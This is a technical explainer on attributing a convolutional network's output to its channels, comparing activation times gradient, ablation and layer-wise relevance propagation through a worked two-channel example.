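# Attributing a neural network's output to its channels: Input times Gradient, LRP and Integrated Gradients

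## Channels, activations and the question an attribution score answers

A convolutional neural network, most often used for images, has layers that apply the same small pattern detectors at every position of their input. An attribution method scores how much each part of the network, or of its input, contributed to a particular output. Much of the early work scored the pixels of the input image, but the same formulas also apply to the detectors inside the network. A user can find out, for example, whether a detector for floppy ears helped the network classify a photograph as a Labrador retriever. Activation times gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients are three widely used families of attribution methods. They can return different numbers for the same detector on the same image, partly because "contributed" has more than one reasonable meaning.

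### The activation block

A detector, or filter, is a small grid of learned weights together with one constant, the bias. At each position of the image, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In most image networks this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The result is the activation of one neuron, meaning one filter at one position. All the neurons that share a filter make up a channel.

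*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on the image classifier GoogLeNet, pictures a layer's output as a three-dimensional block. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. Each cell of the block is a neuron. A slice across the channel axis is a whole channel, and its numbers show where in the image the detector responded and how strongly. A layer can hold hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons, which is one reason to compute scores per channel. Papers in this field also call the slice a feature map, and many call the channel a "filter" or "unit".

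Pooling layers sit between the convolutional layers and shrink the grid of positions. Average pooling replaces a window of neighbouring activations with their mean. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in the window.

A classifier computes one number per class, called the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The target of an attribution, meaning the quantity it explains, is usually a logit. A class probability can rise just because the logits of the other classes fall, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) gives this reason for using the unnormalised score when generating an image that is typical of a class. The target can also be the activation of a later neuron or channel, in which case the scores describe how one layer contributes to another.

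A network small enough to work through by hand will serve for comparing the methods. It has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Channel A has the activations 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 2 in the bottom row, with a mean of 2. Channel B has 0 and 1 in the top row and 3 and 0 in the bottom row, with a mean of 1. Average pooling reduces each channel to its mean, and a single later unit combines the two means:

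y = ReLU(3 × mean(A) − 2 × mean(B) − 1) = ReLU(6 − 2 − 1) = 3

The target is y. Channel A pushes it up, channel B pushes it down, and the −1 is the bias of the later unit.

### The gradient and the backward pass

The gradient of the target with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the target changes when that neuron's activation rises very slightly and every other neuron in the layer keeps its value. Software computes this rate for all the network's neurons together using backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, but starts from the target instead of the training error. It first runs the network forwards, from image to output, and stores the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the target, whose rate of change with respect to itself is 1. At each operation, it multiplies the rate found so far by the slope of that operation, and where a neuron feeds several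 later units, it adds the results from each.

In the example, the sum inside the ReLU is 3. Since this is positive, the ReLU has a slope of 1, and the gradient of y with respect to mean(A) is 3. Each of A's four neurons has a weight of one quarter in the mean, so its gradient is 0.75. Each neuron of B has a gradient of −0.5. The neuron of A at 0 has the same gradient as the one at 4.

Computing the gradient takes little work, and the work does not grow with the number of neurons to score. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing the whole gradient of a single output typically takes two to three times the work of computing that output, and always less than six times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, often about four to five times, and notes that the procedure also needs memory to store the values from the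 forward run until the backward run has used them.

### Activity, sensitivity and contribution

An analyst who asks whether a channel mattered on an image may want to know how active the channel was, how sensitive the target is to it, or how much of the target's value it accounts for. In the example, channel A is twice as active as channel B on average. The target responds one and a half times as strongly to a small change in an A neuron as to the same change in a B neuron, and in the opposite direction. Neither fact alone determines how much of y is due to A.

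Activity is the easiest to read off but the least informative about the target. A ReLU's output is never negative, but its effect on a later unit can be positive or negative, depending on the weights in between. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) object to activation as a measure of importance for this reason. Channel B, for example, is active, but y would be higher without it.

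Sensitivity has the right sign but doesn't account for how much of the channel was present. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments whose total value after ten years is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so new money should go into the second. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. The second investment ranks higher by gradient and the first by contribution to the total, and both rankings are correct.

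Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) note in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while a contribution has units of output. This difference had a practical effect in a regression test in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). Methods based on plain gradients consistently returned a value close to 1 for three variables with linear effects, so they did not measure what each variable had added to the individual prediction.

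An attribution score measures how much one neuron contributed to the target on one input, as a signed number in the target's units. A channel's score is the sum of its neurons' scores over all positions, which is also how Dhamdhere and colleagues score a filter. Summing loses where in the image the contribution arose, and positive and negative scores can cancel, but it gives one number per channel.

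### Removing a channel

The direct way to measure a channel's contribution is to remove the channel and see how the target changes. This is called ablation, and in practice it means overwriting the channel with a fixed value, usually zero. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) sets the filter's weights and bias to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues set the bias to minus infinity, so that the ReLU outputs 0 everywhere. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) clamps the activations of the whole feature map directly. In a plain convolutional layer with a ReLU, all three methods leave the channel at 0 in every position.

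They differ more in what they record afterwards. The first of these works reports the drop in accuracy over a set of held-out images, which measures how much the network relies on a channel in general. Dhamdhere and colleagues record the drop in the predicted class's logit on one image, and only this kind of measurement is directly comparable with an attribution score.

For the two-channel network, ablation to zero gives the following.

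| Channels left in place | Sum inside the ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 | 3 |
| B only | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| A only | 6 − 0 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| neither | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

Zeroing A lowers y by 3, and zeroing B raises it by 2. The ablation scores are therefore +3 for A and −2 for B.

The measured effect of a channel depends on whether the experimenter removes it whole or one neuron at a time. Zeroing only the neuron of A with activation 4 halves the mean and lowers y by 3, to 0. Zeroing either of the neurons with activation 2 lowers y by 1.5. The four single-neuron drops in A add up to 6, twice the drop from removing the entire channel, because y cannot fall below 0.

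Ablation also takes a lot of compute, since every channel needs its own forward run. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, count 22,720 convolutional filters in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Removing them one at a time takes 22,720 forward runs for a single image, whereas a backward pass gives a gradient for every neuron using the compute of a few forward runs. This saving is a large part of the appeal of gradient-based scores.

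### The baseline

Every statement about a contribution compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The baseline is the reference input or activation that represents "otherwise", and setting it to zero is a choice. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) likens this to how people blame a cause by implicitly comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image networks. This is generally different from using zero activations as the baseline inside the network, because biases can make neurons respond to a black image.

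The choice of replacement value can decide the result. Suppose that channel B's mean activation on typical images is 1, the same as its activation here. Replacing it with that mean instead of 0 would leave y at 3, so B's contribution would be 0. In real networks the effect of the choice is hard to predict. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that clamping a unit to its mean activation damaged performance more than clamping it to zero, even though the mean might seem the gentler replacement. Shah and colleagues caution that ablation with either value shifts the activations away from those the network normally produces, rather than removing the component from the computation. Part of a measured drop may reflect this unfamiliar state and not the loss of the detector.

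### Why the removals do not add up

An attribution method satisfies completeness if a layer's scores add up to the target at the actual input minus the target at the baseline. LRP has a related property called conservation. Sundararajan and colleagues regard completeness as a sanity check on how fully the scores account for the output, and as clearly desirable when the size of the output matters and not just the top label.

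With both channels at zero, y is 0, so complete scores for A and B have to add up to 3. The ablation scores add up to 3 − 2 = 1 because each ablation removes one channel while the other is still in place, and A's effect on y depends on whether B is present. A raises y from 0 to 3 when B is present and from 0 to 5 when it is absent.

The final ReLU causes this problem. Without it, the unit would output −1 when both channels are at zero, removing A would lower the output by 6, and removing B would raise it by 2. These effects add up to a drop of 4, which matches the drop from 3 to −1 when both are removed. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a group of attribution methods, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, and in that case the methods all agree. The group includes single removal, activation times gradient applied to the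 input, one form of LRP and integrated gradients. One score per part cannot record how the parts interact. In the example, A would need a score of 3 and B a score of −2, but the two scores would also need to add up to 3.

Completeness does not determine the scores either, because many pairs of numbers add up to 3. If we remove the channels one at a time, the scores depend on the order. If A is removed first, it accounts for 3 and B for 0. If B is removed first, it accounts for −2 and A for 5. Averaging over the two orders gives 4 to A and −1 to B. This average is known in the theory of cost sharing as the Shapley value. Shah and colleagues instead look for the additive scores that best predict the effect of removing whole groups of components, though they concede that an additive model is the wrong form for a network with interactions. Fitted with equal weight to the four rows of the table,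 such a model also gives 4 and −1, and its prediction of y is off by 0.5 in every row.

That agreement is specific to the two-channel case. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two complete methods produce different attributions. The function returns the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first input, because that input determines the minimum. The Shapley value assigns half to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

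When the parts of a network interact, a channel's contribution has no single true value, so the designer of an attribution method must first choose a definition. Activation times gradient uses the slope at the actual input, LRP uses a rule for dividing each unit's value among the units that feed it, and integrated gradients uses the slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

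## Activation times gradient

This method scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the target with respect to that neuron:

score of neuron i = aᵢ × ∂T/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation and T is the target. A channel's score is the sum of these products over all its positions. When the units are the pixels of the input image, the formula is called Input times Gradient.

### An estimate of the effect of removal

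The product estimates how far the target would fall if the neuron's activation went to zero. The estimate comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent line at one point. Near the actual activations, a small change dᵢ in neuron i changes the target by about dᵢ × ∂T/∂aᵢ. Setting the neuron to zero means a change of dᵢ = −aᵢ, so

T with neuron i at 0 ≈ T − aᵢ × ∂T/∂aᵢ

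Each activation's score is the estimated drop in the output when that activation is removed. Because the estimate is linear, the effects of removing several activations add up, so the sum of a channel's scores estimates the effect of removing the whole channel.

The same argument works for any other baseline. If the reference activation is rᵢ, the change is rᵢ − aᵢ and the score becomes

score of neuron i = (aᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂T/∂aᵢ

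Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the plain product is the special case in which every reference value is zero. One way to get the reference activations is to run the network on a reference image and record each neuron's output.

The choice of baseline matters most for neurons with an activation of 0, which always score 0 when the baseline is zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe a small network in which a ReLU outputs 2 on the reference input and 0 on the actual input, while the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The ReLU's inactivity is informative, but its activation times gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the ReLU's difference from its reference, −2, can give a nonzero score.

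A tangent line ignores curvature. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the next terms of the expansion for a smooth network. Each unit has a term equal to half the second derivative times the square of the change, and each pair of units has an interaction term. The first-order score drops both. Because a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, the paper analyzes it using softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU. In an actual ReLU network, the target is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. The tangent is therefore exact until a ReLU between the neuron and the target switches on or off, or a different entry becomes the largest in a max pooling window, after which the error can be any size.

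Ancona and colleagues show that the drop in output from removing a unit equals the unit's activation times the average gradient as the activation goes from zero to its actual value. Activation times gradient is inaccurate when the gradient at the actual value differs from that average, because it uses the former in place of the latter.

### The worked example

In the two-channel network, the gradient is 0.75 for each neuron in channel A and −0.5 for each neuron in channel B. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation gives the following scores.

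| Channel | Neuron scores | Channel score | Drop in y when the channel is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0, −0.5, −1.5, 0 | −2 | −2 |

The later unit computes y = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The two channel scores are 6 and −2, which add up to 4 because they leave out the bias of −1. In a deeper ReLU network, the difference between the target and the total score is the sum of all the biases between the scored layer and the target, each multiplied by the target's gradient with respect to that bias. The method therefore doesn't satisfy completeness, which would require the scores in this example to add up to 3.

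B's score exactly matches the effect of removing B, because the sum inside the ReLU stays positive as B is removed. A's score is twice the true effect. As A's mean falls from 2 to 0, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 3 to −3, passing zero halfway. The gradient with respect to the mean is 3 over the first half of this change and 0 over the second, so it averages 1.5, and 1.5 × 2 gives the measured drop of 3. Each neuron's score still matches the drop from removing that neuron alone. The error appears only when enough of the channel is removed at once to push the sum inside the ReLU below zero.

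A baseline closer to the actual activations can avoid the problem. Suppose A has a mean of 1.5 and B a mean of 1 on typical images. Then A scores (2 − 1.5) × 3 = 1.5 and B scores 0. With both channels at their means, y would be 1.5, so the scores add up to the difference from the actual output of 3. This works because the bias is the same in both cases and cancels, and the ReLU stays on between them.

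### From pixels to hidden layers

Input times Gradient began as a way to improve saliency maps, which previously showed the size of the gradient at each pixel. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues reported that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values improved these maps substantially, and they interpreted the product using the Taylor approximation. Their test network classified 64 by 64 pixel images into 200 classes. They mainly used the product as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from reference activations back through the network. They also showed that one LRP rule reduces to the same product in ReLU networks.

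Sharper maps are weak evidence for a method. Ancona and colleagues note that the original image is one of the two factors being multiplied, so it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. They find a better justification in the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is a rate of change, and multiplying it by the input gives an amount, which is the input's contribution to the output.

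The same formula applies to hidden layers as well as pixels, because a hidden layer's activations are the input to the rest of the network. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues defined contribution scores for any set of intermediate neurons that is sufficient to compute the target. A layer may not meet this condition if skip connections carry values around it, because the target then depends partly on those values. Their paper also describes Grad-CAM, a 2016 heatmap method that weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported in 2018 that papers discussing the importance of hidden units tended to use either the activation or its product with the gradient. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) argues that methods for scoring input features, training examples and internal components use much the same techniques, including gradients and linear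 approximation, applied from different perspectives.

Zero is also a more natural baseline at a hidden layer than at the input. For a ReLU neuron, zero means the neuron did not respond. For a pixel, it means black, or an average colour if the software first subtracts the mean from every image, and a black pixel can be as informative as a white one.

### From a class to channels and on to lower channels

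The target can be a later channel instead of a class. In the worked example, y is the output of a later ReLU unit, so 6 and −2 describe how one layer feeds the next. Backpropagation starts from a single number, but a whole channel is a grid of numbers. The analyst can start the backward pass from one position in the later channel or from the sum of its activations over all positions.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and colleagues) used activation times gradient to build an interactive display of GoogLeNet. It estimated a neuron's effect as its activation times the rate at which the output rises with it. For a chosen image, the display lists the channels that contributed most to a class such as Labrador retriever. Each channel appears as an icon, a synthetic picture that strongly activates it, so the user sees a floppy ear instead of a channel number. Hovering over the icon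 shows where in the image the channel was active and which classes it supports most. Clicking on it shows the lower-layer channels that contributed most to it and the higher-layer channels it supports most, so a user can go from the class to the floppy-ear detector and then to the detectors that feed it.

Because the score is linear in the activations, it also applies to combinations of neurons. A combination's score is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the gradient at the same place. The article uses matrix factorisation to reduce the tens of thousands of neurons in a layer to a few groups of neurons that tend to be active together. An analyst can then score each group. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* applies the same linear approximation to averages of activations over many images, and labels each average with the class it most supports.

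Olah and colleagues wrote that "there doesn't seem to be a clear right answer" among attribution methods and that all the existing answers were probably somewhat wrong. The choice of method didn't matter for their purposes, since the same displays could use another method. In the displays that score image positions, they softened the gradients of the max pooling layers because the raw gradients were too noisy.

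Olah and colleagues worried mainly that parts of a network interact, so that a score can depend on the path by which the parts change. They did not consider this a problem between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. In the worked example, however, channels A and B lie directly below y, and one ReLU is enough to make A's score twice the effect of removing it. If the target is the sum inside the ReLU instead, the mapping is exactly linear and removing A lowers the target by 6, which equals A's score. For layers further apart, they reported from experience that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input. They gave no measurements, but the way gradients behave in deep networks is a theoretical reason to expect this.

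### Saturation and overshoot

The gradient at the actual activation can be much smaller or much larger than the average gradient along the path from zero to that activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate both cases with very small networks. The two examples below follow theirs, with small corrections to the printed formulas and inputs.

Suppose a network computes y = 2x and then z = min(y, 1). With x = 1, the hidden unit y is 2 and the target z is 1. A small change in y has no effect on z, so the gradient and the score are both 0, even though setting y to 0 would lower z from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. A ReLU has no upper limit, but ReLU networks can still saturate, because min(y, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − y). The unit ReLU(1 − y) lowers the target when y is below 1, but it switches off once y reaches 1, so further increases in y have no effect.

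Ablation can also miss a channel's contribution if another channel is redundant with it. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are 0. Removing either input also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. The output changes only if both are removed. The same could happen with two channels that detect the same ear.

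Sigmoid and tanh units, which are common in the gates of recurrent networks, flatten at both ends, where their gradients are close to zero even when the output depends heavily on the unit. The softmax also flattens, so a class probability close to 1 barely responds to small changes in any channel. This is another reason to use the logit as the target.

Gradient times input also missed contributions in a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the correctly classified sequence they plotted, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns. This is one example from the designers of DeepLIFT, who did not show that saturation was the cause. Still, the class required both patterns, so scores that omit one are misleading.

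Overshoot is the opposite error. Let z = max(y − 1, 0) and y = 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so y scores 1.1, eleven times the output. Setting y to 0 would lower the output by only 0.1, because z stops falling when it reaches 0. The score is the drop along the tangent, which continues down to −1 at y = 0. The sum inside the ReLU is 1.1 − 1, and the method attributes the 1.1 to y and the −1 to the bias.

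The score also jumps at the threshold. As y goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the score goes from 0 to 1.01, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues give a similar example with a bias of −10, where the score jumps from 0 to just over 10 as the input crosses 10. Two nearly identical images can therefore give a channel very different scores. A more negative bias makes the jump larger.

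The score can even have the wrong sign. For example, the target z = y − 2 × max(y − 1, 0) rises with y up to 1 and then falls. At y = 1.5 the output is 0.5 and the gradient is −1, so the score is −1.5. Removing the unit would lower z to 0, so its contribution relative to zero was +0.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues call their examples caricatures, but they also report finding incorrect signs in real networks, including one that classifies the sentiment of reviews.

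### Noisy gradients in deep networks

A single threshold causes one jump in the gradient, but a deep ReLU network has thousands of thresholds between an early neuron and the target. A small change in the image can switch many ReLUs at once, so the target's gradient with respect to that neuron can vary almost at random from one image to the next.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained networks with random weights. Each network took one number and returned one number, and had 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

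They also derived how quickly the similarity disappears. The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron is a sum over all the paths of active neurons from it to the output. The analysis assumes that half the neurons in a layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two given inputs, so only half of the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second. Each further layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common, and the correlation between their gradients falls as 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the neuron and the output. Over ten layers it falls to about 0.001.

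This favours hidden layers near the output over pixels, because L is smaller for them, and is consistent with what Olah and colleagues had noticed informally. The correlation falls more slowly, as about 1/√L, in residual networks that also use batch normalisation. Residual networks have skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged alongside the computed result, and batch normalisation rescales each layer's activations.

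The theory covers untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as a network learns, but it doesn't disappear. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes large, erratic changes in the gradient between images that look the same to a person and that the model classifies the same way. Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested on Inception V3, a large image classifier, were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's effect.

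Some of the noise has a regular pattern and comes from the network's architecture. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces much of the fine-grained noise in gradients to max pooling. Convolutions with a stride of 2 can add a checkerboard pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows this using a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. When the target is the sum of the filter's outputs, one pixel in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1, regardless of the image.

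A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the image, computes the scores for each copy and averages them. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5 to 20% of the range of pixel values. Averaging removes fluctuations that depend on exactly which ReLUs are on, but it doesn't help with saturation if the gradient is zero for every copy. Using 50 copies also takes about 50 times as much computation.

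### Cost

Without such averaging, activation times gradient needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to score every channel in every layer for one image and one target.

Each additional target needs its own backward pass, although the software can reuse the stored forward pass. Scoring a layer's channels against 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes, and scoring them against 500 channels in a later layer takes 500. Tracing one class back through a few channels takes few passes, but mapping the full network takes many.

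Taking the baseline from another input requires one more forward pass to record the reference activations. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses this version in language models to estimate the effect of replacing each activation with its value on a second input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all activations.

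## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Activation times gradient uses the slope at the actual activations, so a score can jump when a ReLU switches on. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the target's value and divides it among the units below, one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to explain image classifications pixel by pixel. An analyst scores channels by stopping the procedure at a hidden layer.

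LRP is a family of methods with different rules for dividing a unit's value. In ReLU networks, the simplest rule again gives activation times gradient. The other rules give different scores, and most of the dispute about LRP concerns those that favour positive contributions.

### The backward pass

After an ordinary forward pass, the software sets the target's relevance to its value and the relevance of every other unit in that layer to 0.

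Let k be a unit with relevance Rₖ, and let j be one of the units that feed it. Unit j contributes its weighted activation zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ to the sum inside unit k. The full sum is zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ, where bₖ is the bias. The simplest rule, rule 0, gives unit j a share of Rₖ in proportion to its contribution. Since j may feed many upper units, its relevance is the total of the shares it receives from them:

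Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ

In the two-channel network, y is 3 and the sum inside its ReLU is 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. Channel A therefore receives 6/3 × 3 = 6, channel B receives −2 and the bias receives −1. Average pooling is also a weighted sum, so LRP divides mean(A)'s 6 among A's four neurons in proportion to their activations of 4, 0, 2 and 2. The neurons receive 3, 0, 1.5 and 1.5, which add up to 6.

Rule 0 becomes unstable when zₖ is close to 0. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

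Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε × sign(zₖ)) × Rₖ

LRP scores every layer in one backward pass. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) measured its running time at about three forward passes.

### Conservation and the bias

Samek and colleagues compare LRP's conservation property to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. In the example, conservation holds only if the total includes the bias's share of −1, which must be added to the scores of 6 and −2 to get y.

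LRP does not pass relevance assigned to a bias on to the layer below. In a deep network this happens at every layer, so the total relevance in a lower layer can drift away from the target. Samek and colleagues therefore state conservation between layers only for networks without biases. The drift matters when comparing channels in different layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, make such comparisons meaningful by scaling relevance so that it totals 1.

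The result also depends on where the bias appears in the formula. Ancona and colleagues state the epsilon rule with the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once for every input, but their proof correctly counts it once per unit. Software could also leave the bias out of the denominator. A would then get 6/4 × 3 = 4.5 and B would get −1.5. These add up to 3 only because the bias's −1 is spread over the two channels, taking 1.5 from A and adding 0.5 to B.

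The bias can receive all the relevance. In the saturated target 1 − ReLU(1 − y) from the previous section, the ReLU outputs 0 when y is 2, so the bias of 1 receives the whole relevance of 1 and y receives none. The other rules below give the same result because they all multiply by the activation of the lower unit, so LRP doesn't solve this form of saturation.

### Why rule 0 equals activation times gradient

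The proof writes each unit's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. The target's relevance is its own value, so its factor is 1. Putting this form into rule 0 gives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × aₖcₖ = aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖ × (aₖ / zₖ) × cₖ

The relevance of the lower unit is again its activation times a factor. If f is the nonlinear function, then aₖ = f(zₖ), and the factor is

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ × (f(zₖ) / zₖ) × cₖ

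Backpropagation computes the gradient in almost the same way:

∂T/∂aⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ × f′(zₖ) × ∂T/∂aₖ

Both calculations start from 1 at the target. They differ only in that LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z where backpropagation uses the slope f′(z). For a ReLU with a positive z, the ratio is z/z = 1, and so is the slope. With a negative z, the ratio is 0/z = 0, and the slope is also 0. The factors therefore equal the gradients in every layer, and

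Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂T/∂aⱼ

The ratio is undefined at z = 0, but the epsilon rule sets it to 0. As ε goes to zero, the epsilon rule gives activation times gradient throughout a ReLU network. Biases don't affect this result, since each zₖ already includes its bias. Max pooling needs a separate rule.

Ancona and colleagues proved the general version, which uses the ratio f(z)/z. This ratio also makes the epsilon rule easy to program, because software can run ordinary backpropagation with the ratio in place of each nonlinearity's slope.

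With other nonlinearities, the two methods give different scores. Tanh passes through zero, so its ratio of output to input is its average slope between 0 and z. At z = 3 the ratio is about 0.33 and the slope only about 0.01, so LRP still passes relevance through a tanh unit where it is nearly flat. The sigmoid is 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio grows without limit as z approaches 0. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid or softplus units. They suspect that these large ratios concentrate the relevance on a few features.

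### Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently

In a ReLU network, then, LRP gives new scores only through a sizeable ε or a different rule. The gamma rule increases the positive weights before dividing the relevance:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / (Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) + bₖ + γbₖ⁺) × Rₖ

Here i runs over all the inputs of unit k, and the superscript plus keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. With γ = 0 this is rule 0. In the example, γ = 0.5 raises A's weight from 3 to 4.5, so A contributes 9, B contributes −2 and the bias contributes −1, for a total of 6. A gets 9/6 × 3 = 4.5, B gets −1 and the bias gets −0.5.

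The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α × zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β × zⱼₖ⁻ / zₖ⁻) × Rₖ

The terms zₖ⁺ and zₖ⁻ are the sums of unit k's positive and negative contributions, with the bias included in the sum that matches its sign. The user chooses α and β so that α − β = 1, which conserves relevance at any unit that has contributions of both signs. A larger β gives more weight to negative contributions.

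The z-plus rule sets α to 1 and β to 0, so that only positive contributions receive a share:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ⁺ / zₖ⁺) × Rₖ

The gamma rule approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows. The table compares the rules in the original network and in a version with a bias of −3.9, where the sum inside the ReLU is just above zero.

| Rule | A, B and bias when y = 3 | A, B and bias when y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 0 | 6, −2, −1 | 6, −2, −3.9 |
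| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4.5, −1.5, −0.75 | 0.55, −0.18, −0.35 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 4.5, −1, −0.5 | 0.29, −0.06, −0.13 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | 6, −2, −1 | 0.2, −0.03, −0.07 |
| Z-plus | 3, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |

With the lower bias, rule 0 still gives A a score of 6, sixty times the output. The other rules give much smaller scores. The epsilon rule does this by discarding relevance, so its scores add up to 2.25 instead of 3 in the first column and to almost zero in the second.

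The alpha-beta scores match those of rule 0 in the first column because the positive contributions total 6, twice the sum of all contributions, 3. Rule 0 is equivalent to an alpha-beta rule that sets α to the ratio zₖ⁺/zₖ separately for each unit. Fixing α avoids the very large values this ratio takes when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

Z-plus gives A a score of 3, which equals the drop in y when A is removed. A is the only positive input, so y falls to 0 without it. But z-plus gives B a score of 0, although removing B would raise y by 2. A user who saw only the z-plus scores would not learn that B inhibits the target.

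### Why practitioners mix rules by depth

Many practitioners use different rules in different parts of the network. Samek and colleagues consider the gamma rule particularly suitable for the lower convolutional layers, and rule 0 or the epsilon rule suitable for other layers.

This is because the gamma rule changes the factors in the equivalence proof. Each unit's relevance is still its activation times a factor, but the ratio f(z)/z becomes the unit's output divided by its gamma-adjusted sum. In the example, this ratio is 3/6 = 0.5 with a bias of −1, and 0.1/3.1, or about 0.03, with a bias of −3.9. It falls smoothly to 0 as the unit approaches its threshold, whereas the slope of a ReLU stays at 1 until the threshold and then drops abruptly to 0. Samek and colleagues describe the result as a smoothed gradient, similar in purpose to SmoothGrad but computed in a single backward pass. The gradient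 is also biased towards positive values.

Smoothing is most useful in layers far from the output, where gradients are noisiest. Layers close to the output have fewer jumps to smooth, and negative contributions there often distinguish one class from another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give a typical choice of rules for the image classifier VGG-16. They use rule 0 in the dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit below. In the convolutional layers they use the gamma rule, with γ ranging from 1 down to 0.01, and for the pixels they use a special rule. In a medical application, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the dense classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

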